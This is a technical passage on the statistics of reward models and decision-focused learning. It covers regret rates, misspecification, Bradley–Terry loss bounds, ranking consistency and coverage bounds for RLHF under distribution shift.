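But a bound of this kind has to hold for every distribution, including one in which the two best decisions are almost tied for nearly every x. As n grows, the worst distribution changes, with ever-closer ties. A real problem has one fixed distribution, so Hu and colleagues add a condition that limits its near-ties. For a given x, let Δ(x) be the difference in expected cost between the best decision and the next-best corner of the polytope. The condition is that, for every δ > 0,

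P(0 < Δ(X) ≤ δ) ≤ (γδ/B)^α,

where B bounds the size of the decisions and γ is a constant. For a reward model that picks from a list, Δ is the gap in true reward between the best response and the runner-up, and the condition limits the share of prompts on which that gap is tiny. Setting α = 0 imposes no limit. With α = 1, as in the example above, the share of prompts with a gap below δ shrinks in proportion to δ. A very large α means that close calls hardly ever happen.

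Apart from logarithmic factors, the guaranteed rates are as follows.

| α | Direct regret minimisation | Two-stage learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) |
| 2 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/2) |
| General | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) | n^(−(1+α)/2) |

The rates for α = 1 match the slopes in the simulation. At n = 10,000 they are about 0.002 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

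The two-stage rate comes from multiplying the share of cases where the model can choose wrongly by the regret each wrong choice adds. The prediction error at a typical x is of order n^(−1/2), so the model can choose wrongly only where the gap is of roughly that size or smaller. The condition limits the share of such cases to order n^(−α/2), and each wrong choice adds regret of at most order n^(−1/2). The product is n^(−(1+α)/2). This argument requires the prediction error to be small at almost every x, not just on average. Hu and colleagues show that linear models and decision trees generally meet this requirement.

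The slower rate applies to any method that assumes only that its class contains the right decision rule. Hu and colleagues prove that for each such method, there is a distribution satisfying the condition on which it does no better than n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), up to logarithmic factors. To do better, a method needs the extra assumption that the class contains the true cost function.

### How wrong the model has to be

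A method with low average regret might still occasionally produce large losses. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the whole distribution of regret over random training sets. It studies smooth nonlinear costs, for which the model has to supply a probability distribution, not just a mean.

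Suppose a shop pays 1 for every unit by which its order exceeds or falls short of demand, so the best order is the median of demand. Demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the shop uses a model of this form. Two-stage learning fits the mean by maximum likelihood and orders the sample average, while directly minimising the average cost over the sample leads the shop to order the sample median. Both orders are right on average, but in large samples the median has a variance about 57% higher. Regret near the best order is proportional to the squared error, so every percentile of the regret distribution is also about 57% higher.

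This is a case of stochastic dominance: whatever level of regret one chooses, two-stage learning is less likely to exceed it. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the ordering holds in general, though not always strictly, for large samples and well-specified classes. The reason is the Cramér–Rao bound, under which no standard estimator has a lower large-sample variance than maximum likelihood. They also consider optimising the average cost on the data with no model at all, which comes last. (In the shop's case it is the same as direct minimisation.)

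When the model is misspecified, the ranking reverses. If demand is actually exponential with a mean of 1, its median is 0.69. As the data grows, a shop that fits a normal distribution still ends up ordering 1, and its regret tends to 0.043, while the regret from ordering the sample median tends to zero. In general, the regret of direct minimisation tends to the lowest level available in the class, which may still be well above zero, and the regret of two-stage learning tends to a level at least as high.

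With finite data, the advantage shifts gradually to direct minimisation as misspecification grows, although in these limits the slightest misspecification seems enough to favour it. Suppose demand is nearly normal, but its mean exceeds its median by b standard deviations. With n observations, the expected regret is then about 0.4 × (b² + 1/n) for two-stage learning and 0.4 × 1.57/n for direct minimisation. Two-stage learning is better as long as n is below 0.57/b², which is about 230 observations if b is 0.05.

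*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) develops this comparison into a theory with three regimes. It lets misspecification shrink as n^(−a), where n is the sample size, only to compare it with sampling noise, which shrinks as n^(−1/2). If a is above 1/2, misspecification is mild and two-stage learning has the lowest regret. If a is below 1/2, misspecification is severe and the order reverses, so the model-free method has the lowest regret. At exactly 1/2, two-stage learning has the lowest variance and the highest bias, direct minimisation is in the middle on both, and either can have the lower regret.

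Their simulations of a shop with several products, in which each unsold unit costs five times as much as each unit of unmet demand, follow this pattern. Two-stage learning had the lowest regret at a = 2, and the model-free method had the lowest at a = 0.1. Direct minimisation had the lowest regret at a = 0.5 for both kinds of misspecification they tried.

The kind of misspecification matters as well as the amount. If demand has heavier tails than a normal distribution but is still symmetric, its mean and median are equal, and the wrong model causes no bias in the order. Lan and colleagues derive a formula for the bias and identify directions in which a model can be wrong with almost no effect on the decision. A model can therefore fail a goodness-of-fit test for reasons that are irrelevant to regret.

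*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) splits finite-sample regret into a constant, a term of order n^(−1/2) and a term of order 1/n. The constant for direct minimisation is never higher than for two-stage learning. Direct minimisation has no n^(−1/2) term, whereas a misspecified two-stage model usually has one, which makes its regret vary more from one training set to another. Any advantage for two-stage learning is in the 1/n term. When the model class is nearly right, this advantage makes very large regrets less likely.

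### A surrogate for misspecified classes

Training on SPO+ in place of regret has a consistency guarantee, but Hu and colleagues point out that the guarantee assumes a well-specified model class. They expect two-stage learning to do better in that case anyway.

The perturbation-gradient losses of Huang and Gupta, which Liu includes in a review of surrogates, are meant for the misspecified case. They rest on a fact about the top score. Let U(s) be the highest score in a list s. Adding a tiny multiple h of the true rewards to the scores leaves the same response on top, so U rises by h times that response's true reward. The reward earned by the decision is therefore a rate of change of U, which can be estimated with a larger h:

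estimated reward = [U(r̂ + hr) − U(r̂ − hr)] / (2h).

Model P from the earlier example scored responses A, B and C at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.00, when their true rewards were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. With h = 0.5, adding hr to these scores gives a top score of 1.35, and subtracting it gives a top score of 0.50. The estimated reward is 0.85, so the estimated regret is 0.15, while the actual regret is 0.2.

This estimate has the advantage of changing gradually instead of jumping when A overtakes B. As P's score for A rises from 0.1 below B's to 0.1 above it, the estimated regret falls linearly from 0.2 to zero. A smaller h makes the line steeper and the estimate closer to actual regret, so a developer can reduce h as the data grow. Training then targets regret itself, and the argument does not require the true function to be in the class.

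However, the loss is not convex, and it is still flat when the gap between A and B is large, so training can stall. Like SPO+, it also needs a reward for every listed response.

### Evidence from benchmarks

With synthetic data, researchers can vary how misspecified the model is. Hu and colleagues used a shortest-path problem on a five-by-five grid with 40 roads, where the mean travel costs were degree-five polynomials of five features. Minimising regret directly was too hard to compute, so they used SPO+ instead and compared it with least squares on training sets of 50 to 1,000 examples, with 50 repetitions.

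Least squares had lower regret than SPO+ when the model class contained the true polynomials. SPO+ did better with straight lines, although its regret could still be high. With a flexible kernel model, which could approximate the true function closely but not match it exactly, least squares again had lower regret, only slightly higher than with the correct polynomials. Choosing a more flexible model therefore reduced regret more than changing the loss did. Optimisation may explain part of SPO+'s deficit, since the exact solver had to be replaced with stochastic gradient descent on kernel training sets above 500 examples.

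Mandi and colleagues compared two-stage learning with ten decision-focused methods on seven problems. They tuned each method by its regret on validation data and ran it with ten random seeds. One problem was a similar grid, with 1,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and noise of up to 50% in each cost. They always used a linear predictor, while the true relation had degree 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

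At degree 1, where the linear model is correct, two-stage learning had the lowest regret. SPO+ was slightly worse, and the other decision-focused methods were considerably worse. At degree 2, two-stage learning and SPO+ did best. From degree 4 upwards, the Fenchel–Young loss and implicit maximum likelihood estimation did best. Both methods smooth the decision by adding random noise to the predicted costs. SPO+ did nearly as well at degrees 4 and 6. At degree 8, all but one of the decision-focused methods beat two-stage learning.

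Results differed on a portfolio problem, which involved choosing the assets with the highest predicted return subject to a limit on risk. Two-stage learning did very well even when the true relation had degree 16, and SPO+ beat it only slightly at every degree above 1. The Fenchel–Young loss and implicit maximum likelihood estimation, which had done best on the grid, did worse than two-stage learning. Mandi and colleagues suspect that this is because the risk limit is quadratic, whereas these methods were designed with linear constraints in mind.

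A straight line also fits the portfolio data better than the polynomial's degree suggests. In both problems, the features enter through a weighted sum. Raising that sum from 0 to 1 multiplies the mean cost of a road by 10 at degree 8, but the mean return on an asset by only about 2.5 at degree 16. The portfolio problem may therefore be closer to the mild regime.

These benchmarks favour decision-focused learning by design. Five of the seven problems use a linear predictor. Mandi and colleagues say they chose one for the grid problem to test the methods on imperfect predictions, although a neural network could have been more accurate. Small data sets can remove the advantage. In earlier work on delivery routes, Mandi and other colleagues found no benefit from decision-focused training and attributed this to having fewer than 200 training examples.

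### Which regime a reward model is in

A large neural network can approximate a wide range of functions, so it resembles the kernel model on the grid more than the straight line. It also has many parameters to estimate, which increases sampling noise relative to the bias from misspecification. For both reasons, two-stage learning seems a reasonable default for reward models. A very large data set is a reason to train for the decision instead, because it reduces the noise but not the bias.

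None of the theorems above establishes whether training for the decision helps or hurts a reward model. The conditions for Elmachtoub and colleagues' stochastic dominance result imply that the model has no more parameters than the decision has dimensions, which excludes over-parameterised networks. Hu and colleagues' rates assume that the complexity of the model class is small relative to the sample size. Both results also assume complete cost data, which preference comparisons do not provide.

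A developer could look for signs of misspecification by training the same network on a quarter, half and all of the data, and measuring regret on held-out prompts each time. If regret falls steadily, that suggests most of it comes from sampling noise. If it levels off well above zero, the network may be unable to represent the true reward, although training that stops at a poor solution would look the same. To help separate these explanations, the developer could repeat the test with a larger network, or train one copy for accuracy and another on a decision-focused loss. If the decision-focused copy has lower regret and its lead persists as the data grow, misspecification is the likely cause.

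Measuring regret is difficult because it requires trustworthy rewards for several responses to each prompt. Unit tests can supply approximate rewards for code. For open-ended questions, a developer would have to collect many more ratings per response than training normally uses, especially for responses that are nearly tied. An average over all prompts can also mislead, since a network may be almost exactly right on common requests and badly wrong on rare ones.

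In the shop's case, the crossover at n = 0.57/b² depends on a known constant and one bias that can be measured. The theorems don't provide equivalents of these for a neural reward model trained on comparisons, so a developer can't use them to determine whether 30,000 comparisons are enough for decision-focused training to help.

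## What a low preference loss says about a reward model

Squared loss and SPO+ need a reward for every response, but preference data do not include these rewards. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a low enough excess Bradley–Terry loss still means the reward model's scores are close to the true rewards, up to a constant for each prompt.

### From log loss to reward error

For one pair of responses, let Δ be the true reward difference and Δ̂ the difference between the model's scores. People prefer the first response with probability p = σ(Δ), and the model predicts p̂ = σ(Δ̂). The expected log loss is lowest when p̂ = p, and any other prediction adds exactly KL(p ‖ p̂). Excess Bradley–Terry risk is therefore the average of this divergence over the pairs that people compare. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which also covers reward models for image-style generators,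 likewise describes training as adjusting the predicted win rates until they match the observed ones.

Two inequalities lead from the divergence to the reward error. Pinsker's inequality gives

KL(p ‖ p̂) ≥ 2(p − p̂)².

The sigmoid has slope σ'(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which shrinks as z moves away from zero. If Δ and Δ̂ both lie between −R and R, the slope between them is at least σ'(R), so |p − p̂| ≥ σ'(R)|Δ − Δ̂|. Combining the two and averaging over pairs gives

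mean squared error in reward differences ≤ excess risk / (2σ'(R)²).

The slope is 0.197 at R = 1 and 0.0066 at R = 5, so the constant rises from about 13 to about 11,000.

A more direct argument improves the constant to 2/σ'(R). As a function of Δ̂, the expected log loss has second derivative σ'(Δ̂), which is at least σ'(R), so an error in the difference adds at least σ'(R)/2 times the squared error to the loss. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this curvature to bound the error of a linear reward model fitted by maximum likelihood.

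| Bound R on reward differences | Preference probability at R | Constant via Pinsker | Constant via curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 45 | 19 |
| 3 | 95% | 245 | 44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 11,000 | 300 |

Model P from the earlier example has an excess risk of 0.0037 before rounding. With R = 1, the two constants give upper bounds of 0.048 and 0.038 on its mean squared error in reward differences, which is actually 0.032.

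Other analyses of RLHF use the same conversion with looser constants. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds a difference in rewards by 4e^R times the difference in probabilities. At R = 5, this constant is about 590, while 1/σ'(5) is about 150. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives its bound by way of two other distances between distributions, and its constant also grows exponentially in R.

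An error in the predicted reward difference between two responses adds less to the expected loss when the true difference is large. If two responses are equally good and the model scores one higher by 1, the error adds 0.120. If the true difference is 5 and the model predicts 4, the same size of error adds only 0.005, because people choose the better response about 99% of the time at either difference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) concludes from a similar calculation that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

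### From reward error to regret

Suppose a prompt has m responses and people compare all the pairs equally often. Combining the curvature constant with the Euclidean regret bound for a list gives

regret ≤ √((m − 1) × (2/σ'(R)) × excess risk on that prompt).

For P this is 0.27, and the actual regret is 0.2. With 16 responses and R = 1, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an excess risk of about 0.00007. A developer could hardly verify that, because the lowest attainable risk depends on how often annotators disagree and is usually unknown.

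For large R, this bound is too pessimistic about a simple choice between two responses. A model that predicts a lead of 4 instead of 5 still picks the right response. It picks the wrong one only if it predicts no lead or a lead for the other response, which adds at least 0.11 to the expected log loss on the pair when the true lead is 1, and at least 0.65 when it is 5. Wrong choices between compared responses that give up a large lead therefore raise the log loss clearly. The large constants in the bound matter when the decision depends on the size of a lead, as it does for a KL-penalised policy or when an operator subtracts a cost from the scores.

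These statements are about expected loss and don't account for sampling error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one of N candidate reward functions is the true one. The analysis in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) implies that, after m comparisons, the best-fitting candidate has a mean squared error in reward differences of at most 6e log(N/δ)/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 30,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.009, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.1.

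The guarantees for neural networks are much weaker than those for a short list of candidates. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's preference probabilities converge to the true ones when it scores a d-dimensional embedding of the prompt and response. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound falls as n^(−(1+α)s/((1+α)s+d)), where n is the sample size, s measures the smoothness of the true preference probabilities and α comes from a regularity condition. With s = 2, α = 1 and d = 100, the exponent is −1/26, so halving the bound would take 67 million times as much data.

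All of these bounds also describe the error only on the kind of responses that people compared.

### The missing constant

Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, but it does not affect the choice among responses to that prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that it does not affect the optimal KL-penalised policy either. The constant does matter when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, if an operator sends a question to a human expert whenever the best score is below 0.5, that decision depends partly on a constant that the training data did not determine.

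Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another. They suggest this mainly to improve label quality, because rewards differ more across prompts than within one. In their Gaussian example, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly at one level of reward variance and 84% when the variance is ten times as large. But when the gap between two rewards is wide, the log loss also provides less information about its size, so more accurate labels do not always lead to better estimates of the rewards.

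### Consistency within a model class

Developers often judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, so theorists have asked whether minimising the log loss also minimises ranking error, the share of comparisons the model gets wrong.

The classical requirement is Bayes-consistency: in the limit, minimising the surrogate loss over all functions also minimises the target loss. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) argues for a stronger guarantee, because Bayes-consistency holds only asymptotically and doesn't apply to a restricted set of functions. A developer searches within a class H, such as networks of one architecture with bounded weights. An H-consistency bound has the form

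ranking error − lowest in H + gap ≤ Γ(surrogate risk − lowest in H + surrogate gap),

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. The gaps, called minimizability gaps, measure how much worse the best single model in H does than a procedure that could pick a different model from H for every pair.

Such bounds exist for only some losses. In multi-class classification, Zhong's thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), derives them for the logistic loss but shows that one well-known family of hinge losses has no useful bound in general.

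Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove a negative result for preference learning. They assume that:

- for any pair and either label, some model in H ranks the pair accordingly;
- for any ε > 0, there is a pair of responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in H;
- H contains the function that scores everything zero.

They call the second condition equicontinuity, although it is weaker than the usual definition, and suggest near-synonymous responses as an example. Under these conditions, any Γ that works for every distribution of comparisons must be at least 1 everywhere. Ranking error never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless.

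The proof uses only one pair. Suppose people always prefer y′ to y, and no model in H scores the two more than 0.01 apart. The zero function gives a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as choosing y, so its ranking error is 1, while another model in H ranks the pair correctly and has an error of 0. The zero function's log loss is 0.693, and no model in H can get below 0.688, so its excess surrogate risk is only 0.005 even though its ranking error is as large as possible. Choosing a pair whose scores must be even closer makes the excess arbitrarily small. Both gaps are zero because there is only one pair.

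The convention about ties is not essential, because the first condition guarantees that some model in H scores y strictly above y′ with an excess log loss of at most 0.01.

The abstract of *Mind the Gap* states that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave ranking error arbitrarily high. This is true of the excess loss but not of the loss itself. Every misranked comparison has a log loss of at least log 2 (about 0.693), so ranking error is at most the average loss divided by 0.693. An average loss of 0.07 would therefore guarantee an accuracy of at least about 90%, but noisy human labels rarely allow a loss that low. A loss of 0.5 guarantees only 28%.

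The second condition is also more restrictive than its description as typical of neural networks suggests. It fails if H allows any model's scores to be multiplied by any positive number, because some model then separates each pair as widely as one likes. Mohri and Zhong use this kind of scaling to prove that minimising the logistic loss is consistent when there are finitely many pairs, the labels are noiseless and the class can rank every pair correctly.

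### When Bradley–Terry holds

The negative result allows any distribution of preferences. Mohri and Zhong show that the surrogate gap vanishes if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward function is in H. Excess risk within the class is then the same as excess risk over all functions, and Pinsker's inequality supplies a useful bound. A misranked pair has p on one side of ½ and p̂ on the other, or exactly at ½, so its divergence is at least 2(p − ½)². Ranking it wrongly adds |2p − 1| to the ranking error. By Jensen's inequality,

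excess ranking error ≤ √(2 × excess risk).

The one-pair counterexample cannot occur when H contains the true reward. If no model in H separates y from y′ by more than 0.01, the true rewards also differ by at most 0.01. People then prefer the better response at most 50.25% of the time, so ranking the pair wrongly adds at most half a percentage point of error. In the counterexample, people unanimously prefer one response, while every model in H predicts a nearly even split.

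### Margins as a repair

Mohri and Zhong first restore consistency by requiring every model in the class to separate every pair by at least a margin γ. When the gaps are zero, the excess ranking error for the logistic loss with scale β is then at most 1/(βγ) times the excess surrogate risk. The margin requirement is too strict for a continuous network whose preference between two responses changes as the prompt varies continuously, because the difference between their scores must pass through zero.

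They therefore add a margin γ to the loss by replacing the score difference u with u − γ, so that a correct ranking is still penalized when its lead is small. The new bound multiplies the excess risk by 1/log(1 + e^(βγ)) and adds an approximation gap for the margin. This gap can be large. When β = 1, γ = 2 and no score difference exceeds 1, it is at least 0.62 even if the class contains a perfect ranker.

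Noise in the labels also raises the gap. Suppose people prefer one response 70% of the time and β = 1. Suppose also that γ = 0.7, the fixed margin in some of Mohri and Zhong's experiments. The gap is at least 0.56 for any class, but misranking that pair adds only 0.4 to the ranking error, so the guarantee cannot rule out misranking it. The guarantee is informative mainly when labels are nearly noiseless.

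A uniform margin also requires a clear preference between two responses even when they mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin proportional to a distance between the two responses, such as the cosine distance between their embeddings.

### What the experiments show

Mohri and Zhong mainly compared SA-DPO with standard DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin and no reference policy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback preference data set, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the smaller Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. They trained only small added weight matrices and averaged the results of five runs. To make the comparison fair, they scaled SA-DPO's margins to average 0.7, the value that a search had selected for SimPO. They then split the test pairs at the median semantic distance.

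| Ranking accuracy | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct pairs | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar pairs | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct pairs | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar pairs | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO came first in every row, but mostly by one or two points. The large gain was on the most ambiguous pairs, where a wrong ranking probably does the least harm.

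To test the resulting policies, Mohri and Zhong had the Qwen models answer 200 held-out prompts in the style of MT-Bench, a conversational benchmark. PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, ranked SA-DPO's answer above standard DPO's 58.5% of the time. With 200 independent comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 65%, so SA-DPO probably has an advantage by PairRM's rankings. But PairRM is itself a learned proxy. Mohri and Zhong also report no such comparison with SimPO, which would have shown whether adapting the margin helps more than just having one.

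Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 synthetic pairs of near-identical responses, DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to SA-DPO's smaller margins on synonyms, but they also report that SA-DPO separated these pairs by more than DPO did (6.32 against 1.70). The other experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a margin of 1. Accuracy was 71.6% with DPO's logistic loss, 94.5% with a squared loss and 99.7% with a cubic hinge loss. Human labels are too noisy for a model to predict 99.7% of new ones, so this figure probably measures fit to the training data.

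### Ranking errors and regret

The negative theorem is about ranking error, which counts misranking two nearly equivalent responses as a full mistake. Regret measures only the reward lost. If two responses have the same meaning and their true rewards differ by 0.001, choosing the worse one loses only 0.001 in reward, so the theorem's counterexample need not be a problem for decisions.

A model class that can barely separate similar texts is a problem when those texts have very different values, such as two medical answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug. Suppose the true difference in value is 5 and every model in the class separates the answers by less than 0.01. A model can then score the dangerous answer higher while its log loss is within 0.01 of the best in the class. SA-DPO with embedding distances would give this pair a small margin when it needs a large one. Mohri and Zhong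 also mention setting the margin by the reward gap that a trusted teacher model predicts, which would be better suited to limiting regret.

High ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee low regret either. Suppose a prompt has ten responses, the best worth 1.00 and the others worth 0.08, 0.07 and so on down to 0.00. A model that swaps the top two and ranks everything else correctly gets 44 of the 45 pairs right, for an accuracy of 98%, but has a regret of 0.92. A model that puts the best response first and reverses the other nine has an accuracy of 20% and a regret of zero.

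Regret can also change with the number of draws, even when accuracy stays the same. If the reference policy produces the ten responses with equal probability, best-of-4 sampling with the 98% model gives an average true reward 0.09 lower than choosing by the true rewards. In best-of-50 sampling the difference is 0.91, because the sample nearly always contains the two responses the model confuses.

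Accuracy gives a weak bound on regret when the list of responses is short. Regret can be positive only if the model misranks at least one pair. With m responses and rewards that differ by at most R, average regret is therefore at most R × m(m − 1)/2 × the ranking error over all pairs. For ten responses, 99% accuracy guarantees only that average regret is at most 0.45R. Weighting each misranked pair by its true reward gap removes the factor R and gives a much tighter bound, but binary labels don't record the gap.

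A count of ranking errors doesn't measure how large the errors are. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), training on graded preferences instead of binary ones reduced the number of misranked pairs by 35%, from 433 to 282, but reduced the average margin by which the model was wrong by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. These margins are in each model's own score units, so part of the fall may only reflect a smaller scale. Shang and colleagues find that an error in scoring a response is usually harmless to policy training if the score stays below the starting policy's average, because training rarely raises the probability of a response scored that low. The exception is when the response is truly the best one.

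Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same choices. This is true when the model is used to pick the highest-scoring response. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a model with perfect accuracy is optimal for best-of-n sampling but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF.

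In the example with A, B and C, a model that returns one tenth of each true reward ranks every pair correctly, but at β = 0.5 its KL-penalised policy has a regret of 0.112 under true reward minus the penalty. P misranks one pair in three and has a regret of 0.014. P would have had the lower log loss here, because log loss depends on the size of the reward differences.

### Preferences that no reward function explains

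The conversion from log loss to reward error assumes that a true reward exists and that people's choices follow the sigmoid of its differences. Sun and colleagues explain that this means each annotator sees the true value of a response plus a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. If the differences were instead standard normal, the true rewards would still rank the responses correctly, but a Bradley–Terry model could not match all the probabilities. Suppose A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. Each of those preferences has log-odds of 1.67, so a model that matched both would predict log-odds of 3.34 for A over C, when the actual log-odds are 3.76.

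Cycles are a more serious violation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that they occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. They can also arise in a group whose members are each consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

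With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and has a loss of 0.693. A model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.637. No reward function can close that gap. A developer who sees a loss of 0.693 might conclude that people have no preferences.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That cannot hold for every number of responses and mix of opinions, because with three responses and uniformly random rankings, the probability of a cycle tends to only about 9%.

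Even without a cycle, the best-fitting scores can disagree with the majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* notes that the Bradley–Terry optimum ranks responses by Borda count, or equivalently by average win rate. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The fitted model therefore ranks B above A and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

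Choosing B is a mistake if the downstream objective is to satisfy the majority, but B may be better on average if those who prefer A prefer it only slightly. Binary comparisons don't record how strong a preference is. The fitted order also depends on which pairs people compare, and A would rank first if most comparisons were between A and B. A low excess loss over the best-fitting reward function still means that the model's scores are close to that function's, but choosing the options that function scores highest may not serve the downstream objective.

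Some researchers do without a single score for each response. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a general preference model that represents each response as a vector and computes a preference score for each pair, which changes sign when the two responses are swapped. Such a model can represent a cycle, but it does not provide a highest-scoring response to choose. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* discusses Nash learning from human feedback, which instead treats alignment as a two-player game and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, that policy gives each response a probability of one-third.

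Another approach is to use several reward functions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that the cycles in language models' choices come from a mixture of consistent orderings. This possibility matters when language models replace human annotators. The paper's model combines several Bradley–Terry components with some purely random choices. Pairwise data may not be enough to recover such a mixture. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of annotators' preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

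## When the policy leaves the reward model's training data

The bounds so far cover the reward model's average error on the responses that people compared, which usually come from the reference policy. A policy trained on the reward model's scores produces different responses. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score high because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The reward model therefore tends to overrate the trained policy's responses.

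Suppose that true rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's errors are independent of them and normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.5, the exact KL-penalised policy has an average score 2.5 above the reference policy's. True reward accounts for 2.0 of that gain and error for 0.5, even though a test on the reference policy's responses would show no bias.

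In this example, true reward keeps rising as β falls, because 80% of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. If the errors have heavier tails than the rewards, the very highest scores come mostly from errors, and true reward can fall.

### The coverage bound

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the value a policy appears to have under the learned scores and its true value. Let w be the density ratio, which is how many times as likely a prompt and response are under the policy as in the reward model's training data. Averaging the error over the policy's responses gives the same result as averaging w times the error over the training data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

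|learned value − true value| = |E[w × error]| ≤ √E[w²] × √E[error²],

where the averages run over the training data. The second factor is the root mean squared error, s. The first is the coverage coefficient, C. Since w averages 1, E[w²] equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, or the variance of w. The bound is therefore

value gap ≤ √(1 + χ²) × s.

A KL penalty doesn't change the gap, because it lowers both values by the same amount. C is 1 when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the training data, and infinite if the policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the training distribution.

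The bound can hold with equality. Take one prompt and a response Z that the reference policy produces with probability 0.001. Z is worth 0, but the model scores it 1. Every other response is worth 0.9 and is scored 0.9. The mean squared error is 0.001 × 1² = 0.001, so s is 0.0316. A policy that always picks the top-scoring response returns Z, so w is 1,000 on Z and 0 elsewhere. E[w²] is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, so C is 31.6. The bound is C × s = 1. The policy's learned value is 1 and its true value is 0, so the gap is also 1.

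This error would barely raise the training loss. If people compare pairs drawn independently from the reference policy, Z appears in only 0.2% of them, and the excess Bradley–Terry risk is about 0.0002, a sixteenth of model P's excess risk in the earlier example.

The gap equals the bound only if each response's error is proportional to w. This happens when one rare response carries all the error and the policy picks the response with the top score. When errors are unrelated to the policy's changes, the gap is much smaller than the bound.

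Prompts can shift as well as responses. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a policy coefficient, with the policy coefficient taken at the worst prompt. Suppose coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use. The prompt coefficient is then 1.67, and a policy coefficient of 4 would give a C of at most 6.7. Labelling more coding questions would lower the prompt coefficient, and labelling responses closer to the policy's own would lower the policy coefficient.

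Testing the policy on more prompts doesn't close the gap if the same reward model scores the results. Tang and colleagues also bound the sampling error in such a test. That error shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but the coverage term stays the same.

### From the value gap to regret

A value gap is not yet regret, since a model that overrates everything equally still leads to the best decision. The three-bracket argument behind the plug-in bound also works here. Let π̂ be the policy that is best under the scores and π\* the one that is best under the true rewards. The first bracket is the error in valuing π\*, the middle one is at most zero, and the last is the error in valuing π̂. Applying the coverage bound to both policies gives

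regret ≤ [C(π̂) + C(π\*)] × s.

In the example, the reference policy with Z removed is one of the best policies, and its coefficient is barely above 1. The bound is 1.03 and the regret is 0.9.

A constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out of this expression, so s can be the standard deviation of the error within each prompt. That is the part of the error that comparisons can identify. If people compare two independent draws from the reference policy, the mean squared error in reward differences is twice the variance of the error. The curvature bound for the log loss then yields

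regret ≤ [C(π̂) + C(π\*)] × √(excess risk / σ'(R)).

If reward differences are at most 1 and the excess risk is 0.001, the square root in the bound is 0.071. Coefficients of 3 and 2 would then give a regret of at most 0.36.

### Best-of-n as a shift in distribution

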